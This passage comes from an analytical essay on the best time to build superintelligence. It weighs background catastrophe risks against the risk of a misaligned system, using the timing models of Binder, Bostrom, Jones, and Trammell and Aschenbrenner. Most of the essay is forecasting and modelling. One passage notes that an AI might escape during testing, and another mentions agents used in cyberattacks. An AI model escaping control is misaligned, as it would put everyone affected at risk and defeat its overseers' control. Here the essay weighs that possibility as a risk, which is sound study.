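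The evidence on whether AI has changed this is mixed. A randomized trial published in 2026 tested whether AI models helped 153 people with little laboratory experience do biological work, and found no significant difference on the main measure. The trial used models from mid-2025 and, given its size, could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested beginners, whereas developers have become more concerned about people who already have skills and money. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons.

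Misuse of AI for cyberattacks has developed faster. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, two months after the attack by its agents. A ban on superintelligence would not remove this danger if it allowed existing agents to keep running. It would also leave the risk that AI worsens a military crisis, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list separately from the loss of control over a superhuman system.

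### Disasters that would end only the deliberation

A nuclear war or a pandemic is far more likely to interrupt a tool-only period than to end humanity. The forecasts for nuclear weapons show this most clearly, because forecasters answered questions about events of very different sizes. Converted to yearly rates, their medians are:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
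| Human extinction | 0.007% | 0.001% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Deaths of more than a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 0.05% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Deaths of at least 10 million people | 0.25% | 0.05% | Williams and colleagues |
| More than 1,000 deaths from one use of a weapon | 0.56% | 0.50% | Forecasting Research Institute |

On these figures, experts thought a nuclear catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was about 15 times as likely as nuclear extinction, and superforecasters thought it was more than 50 times as likely. A single use of a nuclear weapon that killed a thousand people was five to ten times as likely as that catastrophe. This estimate runs only to 2030, and the expert figure comes from four nuclear specialists.

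The table also has an inconsistency that suggests its estimates are imprecise. Any event that killed a tenth of humanity would kill at least 10 million people, so the rate for 10 million deaths ought to be higher, but the superforecasters' two rates are the same. The estimates come from different surveys two years apart, and small differences between them may be mostly noise. The gap between the rates for extinction and for the lesser disasters is much larger.

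Extinction is so much less likely because a nuclear war would leave many people alive. Forecasters in the tournament noted that a war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere and some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. The greatest uncertainty is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, while Jon Reisner and colleagues expected far less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. If Xia's team is right, even a regional nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, and governments far from the fighting would spend years securing food.

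The tournament's teams estimated how often a disease had killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Their most common answer was 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year. The 1918 influenza pandemic was one such event, killing between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. The historical rate would imply a 20 to 24 percent chance of another by 2100, although most forecasters gave a lower chance because medicine has improved. Even at half that rate, such a pandemic would be about twice as likely in any year as all of Ord's non-AI existential catastrophes combined.

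Not all of these disasters would stop people from deliberating. Covid-19 killed more than 10 million people by most estimates of excess deaths, yet governments kept functioning and AI research continued. Where a disaster strikes matters as much as how many people it kills. A nuclear exchange between the United States and China might kill fewer people than a pandemic but still destroy the agreement that most plans for a long delay depend on. The survivors would probably return to the question of superintelligence with weaker institutions, and perhaps while each side was racing to build it.

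An agreement could also collapse if China invaded Taiwan, because an invasion could end cooperation between Washington and Beijing on AI even without nuclear war. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave a 25 percent chance of an invasion by 2030, and thought that one would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The chance of an invasion works out to about 5 percent a year, roughly seventy times Ord's rate for existential catastrophe without AI.

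## How does the risk of waiting compare with the risk of building?

Alexander guesses that waiting would start to do more harm than good after some decades. A short calculation can test this by comparing the background risks, which add up during the wait, with the risk from superintelligence, which shrinks if safety research progresses.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk grows with the time spent exposed to it, as with asteroids. Unless someone learns to deflect them, EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Bostrom also gives the example of a soldier, who is more likely to be shot by a sniper the longer he keeps his head above a parapet.

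Transition risk, Ord's term from *The Precipice*, is what Bostrom calls step risk. It ends once the change is complete. Running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger, and Bostrom thinks creating superintelligence may be similar. The danger would depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps very little on whether the system took milliseconds or hours to become superintelligent.

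Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, described state risks as ones to address as fast as possible and transition risks as ones to manage sustainably. These aims conflict in a tool-only period, because an aligned superintelligence might be the fastest way to end the state risks, but hurrying to build it would raise the transition risk.

Most of the dangers people would face during a tool-only period are state risks. Natural disasters clearly are, and so is nuclear war, which Bostrom attributes to an international system with no authority above the rival states. Misuse of existing AI systems is also a state risk as long as those systems remain available. Engineered pandemics are harder to place. McAleese counts them as step risks because they come with a new technology, but the knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen remains once people have it. It is more accurate to say that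 advances in biology raise humanity's state risk.

A breach of the ban on superintelligence has features of both the risk of waiting and the risk of building. The chance that someone breaks the ban grows every year, and whoever breaks it takes the risk of the transition to superintelligence with whatever preparation exists by then.

Bostrom judged in 2014 that state risk was low. He wrote that an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stayed at its current level, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might greatly improve humanity's preparation. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to his book, offers the "Great Filter" as a reason to doubt this. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so perhaps something usually stops civilisations before they spread between the stars. A runaway AI would probably spread visibly too, which suggests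 that the usual obstacle is something else. This is weak evidence of present danger, since life or intelligence may be rare.

A more practical problem is that a tool-only period would pause superintelligence while other technologies advanced. Bostrom points out that superintelligence would reduce the risk from advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risk from superintelligence. People would therefore face both risks if nanotechnology came first, but only the risk from superintelligence if the order were reversed.

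Working from Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the risk from other new technologies this century at about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. On those numbers, unless a delay made AI safer, people would face a total risk of 10 percent if superintelligence came first and about 17.6 percent if it came last. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk. If that were also true today, a delay that lowered the risk to 45 percent would be enough to justify facing all the other technologies first.

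### A model of when to build

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of the choice between waiting and building. He assumes that humanity can build superintelligence at any time, that an aligned system would secure a good future forever, and that a misaligned one would cause extinction. The aim is to make the good future as likely as possible.

Let *S*(*T*) be the chance that humanity survives all other dangers until year *T*, and let *p*(*T*) be the chance that a system built in that year is aligned. A good outcome requires both, so its probability is

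*P*(*T*) = *S*(*T*) × *p*(*T*)

The background hazard *h* reduces the chance of survival at the rate *S*′ = −*hS*, where the prime marks a rate of change per year. Differentiating *P* gives

*P*′ = *S* × (*p*′ − *hp*)

The chance of a good outcome therefore rises with further waiting as long as *p*′/*p* is greater than *h*, and it peaks when

*p*′/*p* = *h*

Another year of waiting adds *p*′ to the chance *p* that the system is aligned. It also lowers the chance of a good future by *h* times *p*, where *h* is the background hazard, because a catastrophe during that year would destroy a future that had only a chance *p* of going well. If the system had an even chance of being aligned, this loss would be half the background hazard.

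To get a date from this, Binder assumes that the risk of building, *r* = 1 − *p*, falls by a constant fraction *L* each year. This fraction is the safety progress. If *r*<sub>0</sub> is the risk today, then

*r*(*T*) = *r*<sub>0</sub> exp(−*LT*)

It follows that *p*′ = *Lr*, and the condition for the peak becomes *Lr* = *h*(1 − *r*). Solving for *r* gives the highest risk worth accepting:

*r*\* = *h*/(*h* + *L*)

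People should wait while the risk is above *r*\* and build once it has fallen that far, which takes ln(*r*<sub>0</sub>/*r*\*)/*L* years.

Take a risk of 50 percent today, safety progress of 10 percent a year and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Then *r*\* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, and the risk reaches that level after 39 years. With a background hazard of 1 percent, *r*\* is about 9 percent and the wait is 17 years. (*L* is a continuous rate, so 10 percent means a fall of about 9.5 percent over each full year. With a fall of exactly 10 percent, the first wait would be 38 years.)

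| Year in which people build | Chance of a good outcome, hazard 0.1% | Chance of a good outcome, hazard 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| 30 | 94.6% | 72.2% |
| 40 | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 60.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.8% |

With the lower hazard, building at any time between year 30 and year 50 is less than one percentage point worse than building at the best date. Building 20 years too early loses about four points, while building 20 years too late loses about one. With the higher hazard, the date matters more, and waiting 50 years would lose most of the gain.

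Waiting is not always right. If safety progress and the background hazard are both 1 percent a year, *r*\* is 50 percent. Humanity should then build at once if the risk of building is 50 percent, although waiting ten years would only lower the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

### How the speed of safety progress changes the answer

Estimates of background hazard differ widely, but the best date in Binder's model varies much less because the wait depends on the logarithm of the hazard. With safety progress at 10 percent, Ord's figures for dangers other than AI imply a wait of about 42 years, the tournament specialists' figures about 55, and the superforecasters' about 85. The superforecasters' hazard is more than 70 times lower than Ord's, but the wait is only about twice as long.

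The rate of safety progress affects the best wait far more than the background hazard does. With the background hazard at 0.1 percent and the risk of building today at 50 percent, the best wait is 23 years if safety progress is 20 percent a year, 65 years at 5 percent, 118 years at 2 percent, and 170 years at 1 percent. Binder chose 10 percent as an illustration, and no measurement supports it over the other rates. People who disagree about how long to wait may therefore disagree mainly about alignment research, even if they argue about nuclear war.

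McAleese starts from the same 50 percent but guesses that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He compares this with a state risk of about 0.003 percent a year from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters, a figure he also takes from Ord. Each year of waiting would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and he concludes that state risk alone would allow a delay of a thousand years.

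The dangers from other new technologies make the comparison much closer. Spread evenly over a century, McAleese's 8 percent estimate for these dangers adds about 0.09 percent a year, roughly 30 times his figure for state risk. He therefore thinks it would probably be unwise to delay for hundreds or thousands of years. But if each year of delay cut the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point, that gain would still be more than ten times the combined yearly risk from state risk and other new technologies.

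McAleese says people should hurry if the other dangers exceed about 1 percent a year. By Binder's rule, that threshold is too low at the start. When a system has only an even chance of being aligned, raising that chance by one percentage point a year justifies waiting unless the other dangers exceed 2 percent a year. The threshold falls to 1 percent only as the alignment problem nears a solution. If the chance rises steadily by one point a year and the other dangers stay below 1 percent a year, people should wait the full 50 years it takes to solve the problem.

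The best length of wait depends heavily on the pattern of safety progress. If progress cuts the remaining risk by 2 percent a year, a 50 percent risk falls by about one point in the first year and by less in each later year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait would then be 118 years, compared with 50 if the risk fell by one point every year. McAleese thinks progress might be roughly linear because several influences could offset one another. Easy discoveries would run out, but the field would gain researchers, and their experiments would become more relevant as AI came closer to superintelligence. A tool-only period might weaken this last influence, because developers would stop building more capable systems to study.

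There might also be a limit to how far research can reduce the risk of building superintelligence. If that limit were 5 percent, the risk above it shrank by 10 percent a year, and the hazard from other catastrophes were 0.1 percent a year, the best wait would still be about 39 years. But people would then have to accept a risk of about 6 percent, instead of 1 percent without the limit.

Progress could also come in jumps, and Binder's rule can then mislead because, as he notes, it shows only whether waiting a little longer helps at the moment. Suppose researchers made no progress for 20 years and then cut the risk from 50 percent to 5. Under the rule, people would build at the start, since *p*′ would be zero, and would have a 50 percent chance of a good outcome. Waiting for the breakthrough would raise that chance to about 93 percent. But nobody would know in advance that the breakthrough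 was coming, so the decision depends partly on how long people should persist with stalled research.

Bostrom gives a reason to think that calendar time is the wrong measure. Years matter for problems that people solve through experience, such as learning to avoid war. He thinks controlling superintelligence depends more on foresight and theoretical insight, because nobody can practise on a superintelligence beforehand. If he is right, the amount and quality of thought would matter more than the number of years. His argument is weaker now than it was in 2014, since researchers can run experiments on capable AI systems that did not exist then.

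### When the model gives bad advice

If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, Binder's model implies that humanity should eventually build superintelligence however dangerous it is, because the chance of surviving long enough to reach a good outcome shrinks towards zero as humanity waits. If a system had a 1 percent chance of being aligned and research could never improve that chance, the model would imply building it immediately, since a 1 percent chance is better than certain extinction later.

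This conclusion assumes that the hazard will persist and that a good future requires superintelligence. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year that halved every fifty years would, as before, add up to only about 7 percent. If a long, safe future without superintelligence also counted as a good outcome, people should never accept more than a 7 percent risk from building it, and that limit would fall as the world grew safer. This is Ord's sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the two kinds of risk separately, with a hazard that changes as technology advances.

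The best time to build also depends on whose survival is counted. A government that fears a nuclear attack may care mostly about its own survival or that of its people, and a war that humanity would survive could still destroy both. If it puts that danger at 1 percent a year, the formula implies that it should build after 17 years and accept a 9 percent risk. If the hazard to humanity as a whole is 0.1 percent a year, building then would lower humanity's chance of a good outcome by about six percentage points compared with waiting 39 years. Because the government's best choice for itself would be bad for everyone else, any agreement to wait would have to restrain the member that felt most threatened.

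Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. Suppose the technique cut the risk of building superintelligence from 12 percent to 8 percent. A frightened government would now want to build, although humanity as a whole should keep waiting. This would increase existential risk only if the government would otherwise have lagged behind more careful developers. If the risk was falling by 10 percent a year for everyone, the government would have built within about three years anyway, at a risk of 9 percent, and the technique would slightly reduce the risk it took.

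Disasters that would not end humanity have no place in Binder's hazard, but they matter if they end the ban. Suppose that a war destroys the agreement and someone builds superintelligence at once. If the system is as safe as one that people would have built deliberately in that year, the war has not made waiting a worse choice, apart from the deaths it causes. The additional loss comes from haste. Let *d* be the yearly chance of such a breakdown and *q* the chance that a system built in haste is aligned. People should then keep waiting as long as

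*p*′ > *hp* + *d*(*p* − *q*)

If an agreement has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking down each year, and the resulting haste lowers the chance of alignment by 20 percentage points, the last term is 0.1 percent a year. That is as large as the whole background hazard in Binder's first example, and adding it shortens the best wait from 39 years to about 32. A lasting agreement is therefore valuable even if its collapse would not directly kill anyone.

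Binder leaves out futures worse than extinction. He also counts every future with an aligned superintelligence as equally good, so his result would not include any benefit from deliberation that led people to a wiser future. He doesn't count the people who would die of ordinary causes during the wait, though Bostrom does in a 2026 paper on timing.

### Counting by the century or by the transition

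Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends existential risk for good. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far and so permanently. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that people who place enormous value on preventing catastrophe often mistakenly consider cumulative risk over the whole future, when action taken now may change the risk only for a limited period. They also ignore background risk, which is the risk from other dangers that remains after people escape one.

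By the survival formula, even a one in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years would require an average risk of about two in a million per century. That is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Thorstad's opponents therefore need to claim that risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there, which he calls the time of perils hypothesis.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on existential risk, questioned measuring risk per century in a discussion under a summary of Thorstad's paper. He compared a sailor's risk of falling overboard at any time with the risk of falling while putting up the sail. Risk per century describes the first kind of danger well but can mislead about the second.

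In his example, raising the sail carries a 50 percent risk, there is no other danger, and nobody knows when the attempt will come. He estimates the date with Laplace's rule of succession, which bases the chance of an event on how long people have already waited for it. If one century has passed without an attempt, the chance of an attempt in the next is one third. After *N* more centuries without one, it is 1/(3 + *N*). The chance, as seen from today, that the sailor falls in the century after those *N* centuries is

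1/((2 + *N*)(3 + *N*))

The sailor's total risk is 50 percent, and all of it comes from a single act, after which the sailor is safe. The risk per century doesn't show this. It is about 17 percent for the next century and about 0.01 percent for a century ten thousand years away, so the danger seems to fade slowly over thousands of years without ending in any particular century.

A critic replied that the sail analogy obscured the real disagreement. The critic argued that society has always been in transition, and that it is unclear why safety should follow this one. Nuclear weapons were developed within a decade, but the danger from them has lasted ever since, rising and falling with international politics, and future inventions might also create lasting dangers. Cotton-Barratt agreed that nuclear risk is better understood as a state risk, but he still thought most of the risk from AI comes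 from the transition.

The critic then asked why risk should fall almost to zero instead of settling at, say, 1 percent. Cotton-Barratt accepted that it might settle there, and that humanity would then probably not have a very long future. He argued that for someone who values a vast future, some chance of reaching very low risk is enough. He also granted that a gradual decline in state risk would have the same effect as a single transition. By the end, they disagreed much more about how far risk can fall than about the unit.

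That disagreement has a direct effect on Binder's result. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence lowers the hazard to some level *g* instead of zero, and that people want the best chance of surviving to a fixed date in the distant future. Building then saves them only the difference between the two hazards, and the condition for the best date becomes

*p*′/*p* = *h* − *g*

If superintelligence halved a hazard of 0.1 percent, the best wait in Binder's first example would grow from 39 years to 46. If it did not lower the hazard at all, people would have no safety reason to build it while research was still making it safer.

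The value of *g* would depend on who controls the system as well as on whether it is aligned. Bostrom expects superintelligence to remove the danger of wars and technology races if it forms a "singleton", his word for a single decision-making authority at the highest level. An aligned superintelligence that served one government and left the others with their nuclear weapons might remove much less of the danger. It could even increase the danger for a time if those governments feared their weapons would soon be useless.

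## Does the answer change if the lives of people now alive count most?

Binder's calculation counts only catastrophes that would end humanity's prospects. But about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Whether these deaths should count against waiting depends on the moral standard people apply, and counting them can shorten the best wait from about four decades to about one.

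In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes an impersonal standard, which considers how well the whole future goes, including the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives, from a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He then works out what follows from the person-affecting standard.

What counts as background hazard depends on the standard. On the impersonal standard, someone's death from cancer during the wait is a loss, but it barely affects the size of the future. The hazard therefore includes only existential catastrophes, about 0.08 percent a year on Ord's figures without AI. On the person-affecting standard, the hazard includes all deaths, because any death ends that person's chance of benefiting from superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of a world population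 of 8.2 billion, which is roughly ten times Ord's figure.

### From billions of years to a lifetime

Bostrom's earlier work contains the best-known impersonal argument. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he observed that delaying technology loses a great deal, because stars are burning energy that could support enormous numbers of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so, as Ord later argued too, a delay loses far less than extinction would. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (Ten million years is one percent of a billion.) In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a critic traces to Bostrom's essay the belief that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medical decisions or even war.

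In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) takes a position between this view and Bostrom's later one. He asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simple version of his model, which Markus Academy (2023) summarises from a talk, a planner chooses the number of years of use that maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being people get from consumption. Extinction is therefore a large but finite loss.

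An example shows what drives the answer. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner maximises

exp(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

which peaks at *T* = 40 years, with a 33 percent cumulative risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that even unlimited wealth could raise well-being by only a sixth, the planner maximises

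exp(−0.01*T*) × (7 − exp(−0.1*T*))

which peaks after 4.5 years, with a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. People who are already comfortable should not risk much for more goods. But as Bostrom reports, when Jones lets AI lower death rates as well, the risk worth taking rises greatly.

Jones treats AI as a state risk that lasts as long as people use it, whereas Binder and Bostrom treat superintelligence as a single transition. His simple model also leaves out any gain in safety from waiting, which Houlden (2024) added in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*. Houlden corrected his code in 2025 after finding that it had missed cases in which a pause was best.

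### The calculation for people now alive

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

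(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. He later stressed that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he did not mean such a risk would be acceptable.

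His next model lets people wait while the technology becomes safer. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, and *L* the rate of safety progress. The highest risk worth accepting is then

*r*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *L*)

This is almost exactly Binder's formula, with the ordinary death rate in place of the background hazard. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, in Binder's model the wait is 38 years and the risk is about 1 percent.

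Bostrom's constant death rate gives the right life expectancy, but it exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. At his rate of 2.5 percent a year, 22 percent of people would die within ten years, compared with about 7 percent at the actual rate of 0.76 percent. Using the actual rate in his formula more than doubles the best wait, from 9.4 years to 20. The best wait would really be a few years shorter than 20, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

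Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The table shows the best wait when the initial risk is 50 percent.

| What the model includes | Safety progress 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
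| Both of these, and risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting, or giving less weight to years further in the future, lengthens the wait because the extra centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, impatience for it can shorten the wait instead. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. This risk aversion makes people more cautious, but with safety progress of 10 percent a year they would still launch at a risk of about 21 percent.

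### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

Safety progress probably won't be constant. Bostrom expects moderate progress before a superintelligent system exists, because researchers cannot yet examine one. Once they have it, they could study it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help. In his main example, risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for a year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year indefinitely.

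With these figures, people who already had the system and thought it 50 percent likely to kill everyone should pause for 1.3 years. If they put the risk at 80 percent or more, they should pause for 6.3 years. Both pauses end when progress slows. In another example, the system is 20 years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. If people could choose how quickly to build it, they should build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

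A tool-only period would put the delay before the system exists, which he considers the wrong time. Plan A, with its long pause at the level of the best human experts, is closer to his advice. But his rates of progress are assumptions, and the advice fails if simply having the system is dangerous, since an AI might escape during testing or its owners might refuse to pause. Because the leading developers are only months apart, a pause of more than a year would also need rivals to cooperate.

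### A more dangerous wait, or a safer one

Near-superintelligent AI might raise the death rate during the pause by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war, or it might lower the rate by improving medicine. Bostrom examines both possibilities. The table gives the best pause if the system already exists.

| Death rate during the pause | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
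| Unchanged | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubled | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |
| Down to that of a healthy 20-year-old | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
| The same fall, with a lower discount rate | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |

Doubling the death rate matters less than one might expect, though it would add 2.5 percentage points to the yearly rate, or about 200 million deaths a year in today's population. The tournament specialists put the rate of nuclear catastrophes at about 0.11 percent a year. At that rate, even wars that each killed half of humanity would add less than 0.06 points to the average yearly death rate. The danger of nuclear war therefore hardly shortens the best wait on the person-affecting standard.

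Better medicine could lengthen the wait much more. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they would face in ten years at current rates. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would bring such a gain quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. In the discussion under the online version of his paper, he agreed that if people became safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting standard would favour a much slower pace.

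### Objections to the calculation

The main results depend on superintelligence greatly extending most people's lives. Readers objected that only the rich might get life-extending treatments. One pointed out that Bostrom had tested the effect of longer lives without superintelligence but had not estimated how likely they were. If progress on ageing is likely within a few decades anyway, people would lose less by waiting than his main tables suggest. Bostrom replied that such progress would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait, but that it had been slow so far. In Bostrom's example, a 20-year gain in lifespan lowers the acceptable risk to a third.

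People may also value a very long life less than Bostrom supposes. He considers the view that life beyond about 70 adds little, and accepts that it would make the best wait significantly longer. He rejects the view partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone's death for another thousand years.

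Critics objected most strongly to the neglect of future people. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Even a person-affecting calculation could include these wishes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, added that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

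Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting standard should count alongside other moral standards, not replace them. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Another defender cited falling birth rates and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when the question was put in its simplest form. Habryka seems right in his answer to Bostrom that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction.

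Even a modest concern for the future changes the result considerably. A reader who rebuilt the basic model asked how long people would wait to launch superintelligence if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent. The reader also found that one entry in Bostrom's table, 14.3 years, should be about 31.4.

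The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Surgery normally endangers only the patient, who can refuse it, but a launch would endanger everyone, including those who would have refused. Kulveit had made a similar point about the surgery analogy, and Bostrom answered that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but obtaining such consent would take time, which Bostrom's waiting times do not include.

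Under the person-affecting standard, the best launch date also depends on who decides. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, who would lose less by waiting. He argues that the best date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

### What decades of deliberation would cost

The two standards give quite different answers for long delays. The table uses Binder's model, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent, and Bostrom's basic model. In both, the initial risk is 50 percent and safety progress is 10 percent a year.

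| Year of launch | Humanity's chance of a good outcome | Average remaining life of people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50.0% | 700 years |
| 10 | 80.8% | 899 years |
| 20 | 91.4% | 807 years |
| 30 | 94.6% | 666 years |
| 50 | 94.8% | 428 years |

A deliberation of 30 to 50 years is close to ideal on the impersonal standard, but on the person-affecting standard even 30 years is slightly worse than launching now, because so many people would die before the launch. A period of about 20 years is easier to defend on both standards, particularly because the person-affecting optimum is nearly 20 years at the actual death rate. This agreement depends on fairly fast safety progress. If progress is 1 percent a year, the best wait is 170 years in Binder's model and zero in Bostrom's basic model.

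A long deliberation would also change whose interests count, because many of the people alive at its end would have been born after it began. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that if each new generation repeated the calculation, it would always decide to wait just as long. That would not happen while safety improved, since a lower risk would shorten the remaining wait. But Bostrom warns that the launch could be postponed forever if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting several more decades.

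He also models a policy in which the launch date depends on test results instead of being fixed in advance. People begin without knowing how dangerous the system is and test it as safety work proceeds. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In his examples, this does slightly better than the best fixed pause, but only if those in charge let the test results change their decision.

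## Does existential risk build up with time or with technological progress?

In their models, Binder and Bostrom mostly assume that the yearly risk stays constant while people wait. In practice it may change as technology advances, and how it changes affects whether hurrying, waiting or stopping is safest.

Suppose humanity must pass through 30 years of dangerous technological development before it becomes safe, with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The cumulative risk is 5.8 percent. If people developed technology twice as fast, they would get through in 15 years and face a cumulative risk of 3.0 percent. If they stopped halfway, they would still face a 0.2 percent risk each year for as long as the pause lasted.

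Now suppose the only danger comes from three experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of destroying humanity. The total risk is 5.9 percent whether people run them in one year or over a century. A society that ran one experiment and gave up the other two would face a 2 percent risk.

The yearly danger is a state risk, and the experiments are transition risks. The total risk is almost the same in both cases, but only the yearly danger is a reason to hurry. People facing it should never stop halfway, while people facing the experiments have a good reason to stop.

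### Why faster progress could be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economist Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner, examines how both kinds of risk respond to faster progress. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone in 2019. The two rewrote it together in 2024 and revised it again in December 2025 and January 2026.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate *h* depends only on the level of technology, *A*. A given level may include both the means to engineer pathogens and the means to detect them, so the hazard can rise or fall as technology advances. If *v* is the speed of the advance, the cumulative hazard *X* is

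*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ (*h*(*A*)/*v*) d*A*

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is exp(−*X*). The integral over *t* adds up the danger year by year, while the integral over *A* adds it up level by level. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time people spend there, so a faster advance makes the contribution smaller.

A world that spends 50 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then 50 years at 0.3 percent, and is safe afterwards faces a total risk of 18.1 percent. If people got through the first stage in 25 years, the risk over the next 50 years would rise from 4.9 to 9.5 percent, because the more dangerous stage would start sooner, but the total risk would fall to 16.1 percent. Someone who looked only at the next 50 years would therefore wrongly conclude that faster progress increased the total risk.

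In this model, the argument holds however high the peak in the hazard is, although a reader of the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that it would fail if the peak were high enough. People have to pass the peak anyway, and hurrying towards it does not lengthen their time there. The argument would fail if people could avoid the peak, or if hurrying left them less prepared for it. Both are possible with superintelligence.

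If technological progress stopped permanently and the hazard stayed constant at any level above zero, the survival formula implies that a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to the conditions of 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. After enough such returns, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

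A temporary halt adds risk only for the years it lasts. At 0.08 percent a year, roughly Ord's figure without AI, a 30-year halt would add a risk of about 2.4 percent. The model also assumes that only technology changes the hazard. During a halt, governments could still sign treaties and laboratories could improve their safety, so the hazard might fall. It might also rise, because politics would keep changing even if technology did not.

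### How wealth could buy safety

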